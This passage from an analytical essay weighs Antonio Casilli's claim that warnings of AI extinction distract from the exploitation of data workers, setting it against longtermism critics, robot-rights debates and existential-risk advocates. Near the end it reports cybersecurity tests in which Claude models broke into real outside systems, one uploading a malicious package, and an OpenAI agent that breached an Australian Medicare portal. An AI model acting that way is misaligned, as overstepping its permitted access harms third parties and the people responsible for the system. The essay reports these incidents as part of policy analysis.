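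The Nike comparison has the same weakness. It depends on everyone knowing that a shoe cannot suffer, but these researchers are trying to find out whether an AI model could. One can defend the comparison as an argument that a company should deal with the workers first, because they certainly have interests and the models may have none.

But concern for models need not compete with concern for workers. Anthropic could employ several people to study model welfare and still insist on decent pay throughout its supply chain, since the research would hardly reduce the money available for wages. If it neglects the workers, Casilli is entitled to call it a hypocrite, but paying them properly would fix that without settling the question about models. The post offers a magazine article as evidence that model welfare is a distraction. To show this, he would need a case in which it had displaced something,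 such as a labour inquiry that legislators dropped or a wage demand that a company deflected by talking about its models.

### Whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms

Casilli's claim that existential risk "often obscures" more pressing concerns could be about the public's worries, research money, legislators' time or companies' goals. Only the first has had a good experimental test.

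Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, dealt with its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The headlines were assigned at random, so a difference in worry between the groups should come from the headlines. If the distraction argument were right about public concern, people who had just read about extinction should have worried less about immediate harms such as biased algorithms.

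The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not change their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people have a fixed capacity for worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other problems. But survey respondents can say they are very concerned about everything, while an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas the warnings of 2023 went on for months.

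The result is also hard to apply to data workers. Most people had heard that AI might be biased or spread false information, so Hoes and Gilardi could check whether that worry shrank. Far fewer people have ever thought about who labels the data. If the public's concern for these workers is close to zero, extinction headlines can't reduce it by much, though they might help to keep it low by taking up space that newspapers would otherwise have used to report on the workers.

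### Research money and legislators' time

Whether extinction research takes money from work like Casilli's depends on the funder. A public research council with a fixed budget for AI and society may well have to choose between a project on runaway systems and one on working conditions in Madagascar. But a donor who gives to AI safety out of fear of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, or not given at all. The total spent on existential-risk grants therefore does not show how much funding the study of data work has lost. Measuring that would require following particular funders over time to see what they cut. Casilli names no grant or programme that lost funding this way.

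The distraction argument is most plausible when applied to legislators' time, because their hours are limited. The day Casilli and the lawyers published their three measures, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which was mainly about extreme risks from the most advanced models. More than 100 organisations, including trade unions, had protested in an open letter that the summit marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Seats and sessions devoted to extreme risk were not available to them. But without the fear of catastrophe there might have been no summit at all, and the prime minister seems unlikely to have invited the same guests to discuss subcontracting.

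Extinction warnings may also increase the total attention that AI receives. In its *FAQs about FLI's open letter*, the Future of Life Institute claimed that the pause letter had added to a momentum that went far beyond its own efforts. It noted that in the same week the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt a global ethical framework. The letter is unlikely to have prompted these complaints, since other people must have begun preparing them before it appeared. But their timing is evidence against the idea that the letter suppressed other complaints about AI. So is the Italian authority's action over personal data, which came only days after the letter and which Casilli welcomed.

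The European Union's mixed record over the following year doesn't fit the argument very well. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans some kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition and puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Legislators dealt with discrimination, surveillance and extreme risk in a single law, but left out the data workers. In the same year, they passed a separate directive requiring large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains, which is close to the second of Casilli's measures. The EU has since cut that directive back in the name of simpler rules and competitiveness. Ordinary business lobbying, as in this case, might be the first place to look for what takes rules away from workers.

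### What companies intend

The claim that AI companies promote talk of extinction to avoid labour rules fits the pause letter badly. According to the Future of Life Institute, its own staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs, and the other signatories learned of it only when they were asked to sign. The signatories asked companies to stop training their most advanced products for six months, which would have been expensive for those companies.

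The claim fits Altman better, since he ran a company and proposed the rules himself. But to establish it, one would want lobbying records or internal messages showing that OpenAI expected talk of extinction to keep labour rules from being considered.

In the model welfare post, Casilli supported his argument by quoting a 2021 essay by Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry who later became president of Signal. Whittaker wrote that technology companies "coopt and neutralise critique" by funding their weakest critics. But she wrote this before the extinction warnings of 2023, and the critics in the passage he quoted are institutions that "focus on so-called AI ethics". The accusation therefore applies as easily to people who work on bias and fairness as to people who work on extinction or model welfare.

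### The assumption about how large the risk is

Torben Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, noticed that scepticism about existential risk had appeared mainly in the popular press and had received little rigorous academic treatment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), they reconstructed three of the sceptics' arguments to assess them: that warnings of existential risk are a distraction, that the real danger lies in human frailty, and that people will have several checkpoints at which to intervene before a catastrophe.

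The popular form of the distraction argument conflates a claim about facts with a claim about priorities. The factual claim is that attention to extinction reduces the attention that present harms receive. To conclude that people should talk less about extinction, one must also claim that present harms deserve the attention more, and that depends on how likely extinction is.

Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened in newspapers, foundations and parliaments in 2023 and still disagree about whether it was a distraction, because one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the other at one in twenty. Casilli is near the low end. He told Kill in January 2024 that serious research had given up on the idea of a machine that thinks for itself as a human does, whatever interested parties might claim. Casilli and Kill did not discuss extinction, but if he was right,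 the warnings are much less urgent, and almost any attention they take from data workers is too much.

It was an odd thing to say eight months after Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement. Hassabis and Altman are interested parties, but Bengio is a university professor with no model to sell, and Hinton had left his job at Google. They may be wrong about the danger, but a sociologist's interviews with data workers cannot show that they are.

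## How Casilli's critique compares with the AI ethics critique of longtermism

Many others share Casilli's view that extinction gets too much attention. AI ethics critics, the researchers who put discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power first among AI's harms, made the same complaint within days of the pause letter, and several of them trace the problem to longtermism. Casilli reaches similar conclusions by a different argument, which hardly involves longtermist philosophy.

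### The reply to the pause letter

The first footnote of the pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper whose listed authors were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March 2023, they responded in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that AI's harms are already here and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces their list of harms: exploited workers and "massive data theft", synthetic media that reproduce oppression and pollute the supply of information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

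They liked some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had recommended themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and that such language makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

They also called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation, in a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes on a personal blog, and said it was aligned with a future in which "radically enhanced posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Yet they blamed the profit motive for the race to build ever larger models. The two explanations are compatible, since a philosophy might explain who writes a letter and the profit motive might explain who builds the models. But disliking the institute's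 vision of the future doesn't show that the letter is mistaken, and Bengio signed it while keeping his distance from longtermism.

### TESCREAL

Gebru took the philosophical charge much further with the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They coined the word TESCREAL in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, and their paper appeared in the journal First Monday the next year. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to push human beings past their biological limits. Extropianism and modern cosmism are optimistic branches of transhumanism, and cosmists also want to settle space. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world suddenly. Rationalists are a mostly online community devoted to better reasoning,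 many of whom worry about AI. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.

Gebru and Torres investigated which ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they used the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that all seven ideologies descend from early eugenics by way of transhumanism, and that the old preoccupation with IQ is still common among their followers. They also pointed to overlapping membership and to billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into these causes.

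Their argument about safety comes closest to Casilli's concerns. They hold that a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe, because nobody can design proper tests for a product without a defined use. A company that calls building such a system a safety project can then present itself as humanity's guardian while it centralises power and avoids answering for the harm it does now, including to workers.

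The link to eugenics proves less than Gebru and Torres want it to. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also gave statisticians the idea of regression, and nobody gives up regression for that reason. Gebru and Torres also group people who want to stop AGI with people who want to build it as fast as possible. Torres responds on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That may be true, but the two groups would still give a legislator opposite advice about whether to halt a training run.

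### AlgorithmWatch on the arithmetic of extinction

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, objects to longtermist reasoning but does not criticize its origins. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and accept that people in the future matter, but they reject the calculation that longtermists tend to base on this.

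The calculation multiplies the number of lives at stake by the change in probability. Suppose 100 trillion people could live in the future. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion then saves 100,000 lives in expectation, so it ranks above a hospital that is certain to save 10,000. But nobody can measure a change of one in a billion, so this ranking rests on a guess. Loi and colleagues add that the method has no place for rights, because benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

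This is a good objection to acting on tiny, invented probabilities, but it is much weaker against someone who thinks the danger to people alive today is substantial.

Loi and colleagues also accuse the AGI debate of technological determinism, meaning that people treat the arrival of AGI as settled. Altman does talk that way, but people who ask for a pause or a ban evidently think governments can prevent it. Loi and colleagues also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could wreck cooperation and leave us unable to deal with existential threats. This possibility deserves study, but when they call it about as plausible as collapse from misaligned AI, they rely on the kind of subjective probability they criticize.

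### Where Casilli parts company with them

All of these critics mention the workers, and Loi and colleagues list the conditions of people who train AI among the subjects that AlgorithmWatch investigates. But when a face-recognition system misidentifies a woman, most AI ethics critics start with what happened to her, while Casilli asks who labelled the faces. He told Leiderfarb of Expresso that people had so far concentrated on how AI is used and that no one seemed interested in how companies produce it. This was unfair to Gebru and her co-authors, who had put worker exploitation at the top of their list months earlier, but it shows that he also finds fault with AI ethics.

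Casilli also uses a different kind of evidence. In *Behind every algorithm*, he reports that data workers face serious psychological and social risks, and that many of them work alone at home. Fieldwork can establish that such harms exist, which reading longtermist philosophy cannot do. Gebru and Torres's reading of that philosophy is better evidence of why some people fear extinction, a question data workers can tell us little about. Neither method measures whether that fear displaces attention to other problems.

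The two critiques differ most in how they explain the spread of talk about superintelligence and extinction. Casilli's explanation is commercial and doesn't require anyone involved to believe anything about the far future. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (Casilli, 2025), he treated Meta's pursuit of superintelligence as a matter of buying data. Meta had put nearly $15 billion into Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and he wrote that it did so largely because Scale promised training data from highly qualified specialists instead of cheap labour abroad. He likened the arrangement to a Ponzi scheme. He had earlier told Leiderfarb that technology companies favour their investors and pay their workers less and less, which he called "basic Marxism".

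Gebru and Torres think that many influential people do believe it. Loi and colleagues combine the two explanations, arguing that companies like longtermism because it directs attention to risks that don't threaten their present business. Profits are safe if AI stays under control, and would no longer matter if it wiped everyone out. This argument overlooks licences and pauses, which would cost companies money long before any catastrophe. Loi and colleagues also report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship placed a fellow in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who went on to help lead the US Senate's forums on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but it would take more to show that the fellow changed what the senators did.

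The commercial and philosophical explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who warns about AI for commercial reasons should stop once the warnings start to cost him money, while someone who believes them should continue. Altman seems to fit the commercial explanation better, since he asked for licences in 2023 and for light regulation two years later. Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, seems closer to the philosophical one. Each explanation is therefore probably right about some people.

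Casilli names neither longtermism nor effective altruism in the Expresso interview or in his post on model welfare, where both would have been relevant. He does criticise the politics of technology leaders, and his website lists a video interview about "Trump, Musk, and the Other Techno-Fascists". He shares conclusions with the critics of longtermism, but he does not seem to have published a critique of the philosophy, so anyone who cites him against it is probably crediting him with someone else's argument.

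The remedies also differ. Casilli wants rules for production. He asked Leiderfarb whether a German company that recruits microworkers in the Philippines will pay the German or the Filipino minimum wage, and which country's law will apply if they strike. He has also contributed to an international expert report on democracy at work. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose, and Loi and colleagues want assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights.

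A laboratory that paid its annotators well and recognised their union while building a machine meant to do everything would meet most of Casilli's demands. Gebru and Torres would still want it to stop building the machine, as would many signatories of the pause letter, for different reasons.

### Robot rights and model welfare

Casilli's attack on model welfare is closest to *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, which Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale published in First Monday in 2024. They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They also argue that machines should be limited because they harm marginalised people, and that robot rights would work like corporate rights, which have weakened workers, consumers and voters.

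Casilli makes much the same ethical point, with data workers as the people harmed. In his comparison with Nike's sneakers, he assumes the metaphysical point without arguing for it. Birhane and colleagues do argue for it, drawing on phenomenology and on theories of cognition that tie the mind to a living body. Anyone who thinks the right kind of computation is enough for a mind will reject their argument, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

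Casilli could most usefully borrow the AI ethics critics' legal argument, because it holds even if they are wrong about machine minds. If a chatbot had a right to free speech, its owner's lawyers would invoke it, perhaps against a regulator who wanted the product withdrawn. But Long, Sebo and their colleagues did not ask for such a right when they urged companies to assess their models' welfare. A law can forbid cruelty to cows without giving them the right to sue, and a company could likewise take precautions for its models without giving them legal rights.

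### What people who fear extinction reply

A warning can be true even if the people giving it benefit from it, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained of a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. The suspicion had some basis, since the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and he found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition. Even if Tegmark were wrong about Musk, that would not show whether laboratories can control their systems.

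A critic can answer that motives matter when the public cannot check a claim. That is a good reason to discount Altman's word and look for better evidence. Gebru and her co-authors also answered more directly that the "powerful digital minds" in the letter are imaginary. That claim depends on what AI can do, and it was safer to make in March 2023 than it is now.

Many of the people who warn of existential risk from AI have no product to sell. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* noted in 2023 that few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter. More recently, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career on wages and unions, hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Tegmark. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, described this as part of his "descent into doomerism". Gebru and Torres can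 explain such people by conviction and by donors' money. Casilli's account explains Sanders less well, because he gains nothing when an AI company's valuation rises and is unlikely to want labour rules forgotten.

Some of those who warn of extinction from AI now attack the laboratories directly. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the centre's extinction statement three years earlier. By 24 November the centre had counted more than 1,000 signatures on the new statement, according to its newsletter "AISN #86". The new statement is hard to describe as marketing for Anthropic, and its criticism is close to what Gebru and Torres had written about companies that call themselves safety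 organisations. It is weaker evidence of what the signatories fear, because they included accelerationists as well as safety researchers, and also the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI will wipe us out.

Events in 2026 also made present and future harm harder to separate. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and examined them in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In June, an OpenAI agent breached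 an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026).

A break-in is a present harm with an identifiable victim. It is also a small example of what the pause letter's signatories feared, a system doing things its makers did not want. It does not make extinction likely, but it is hard to classify as only a present harm or only a long-term risk.

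The critics do not seem to have answered this point directly, but their earlier writing suggests a reply. Gebru and her co-authors would presumably say that people misconfigured the test and a corporation ran it. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want researchers to give less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society, which would support the same reply. That reply is fair about who should be held responsible for the damage, but it leaves out the models' own part. A model that ignores signs that its targets are real would also be dangerous on the next badly configured network.

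### Rules that both camps could support

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute over the pause letter as an identity-based conflict between people worried about AI's existing effects and people worried about its future ones. The two groups are closer on policy than their language suggests. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* observed that different AI risks share solutions. Its example was a proposal to hold developers legally liable for harm, made by the AI Now Institute, whose researchers mostly study AI's present effects. The pause letter also called for liability.

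Casilli backed a version of this in the measures for data workers that he and a group of lawyers proposed in Libération. He is concerned with harm to annotators, though, and making a developer pay for a break-in does not help them. Legislators would have to write both kinds of harm into the law.

Disclosure duties ought to be easier to agree on. Gebru and her co-authors asked for transparency, and the three-month silence over the Medicare portal shows why anyone worried about runaway agents would want prompt incident reports. The French duty of vigilance law, which Casilli and the lawyers cited as a model, requires large companies to publish their plans for preventing abuses. Casilli does not seem to have taken a position on reporting incidents or safety test results.

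A whistleblower protection law could help people at both ends of the supply chain. An engineer who has watched a model fail a safety test and a moderator in Nairobi who has watched colleagues fall ill may both have signed confidentiality agreements, and such a law could free them to report what they saw. Casilli has described the clauses that keep data workers quiet, but he does not appear to have called for a law of this kind. The French duty of vigilance helps somewhat by requiring companies to set up a channel for reporting risks, but a moderator who expects to lose her job for using it will probably stay silent.
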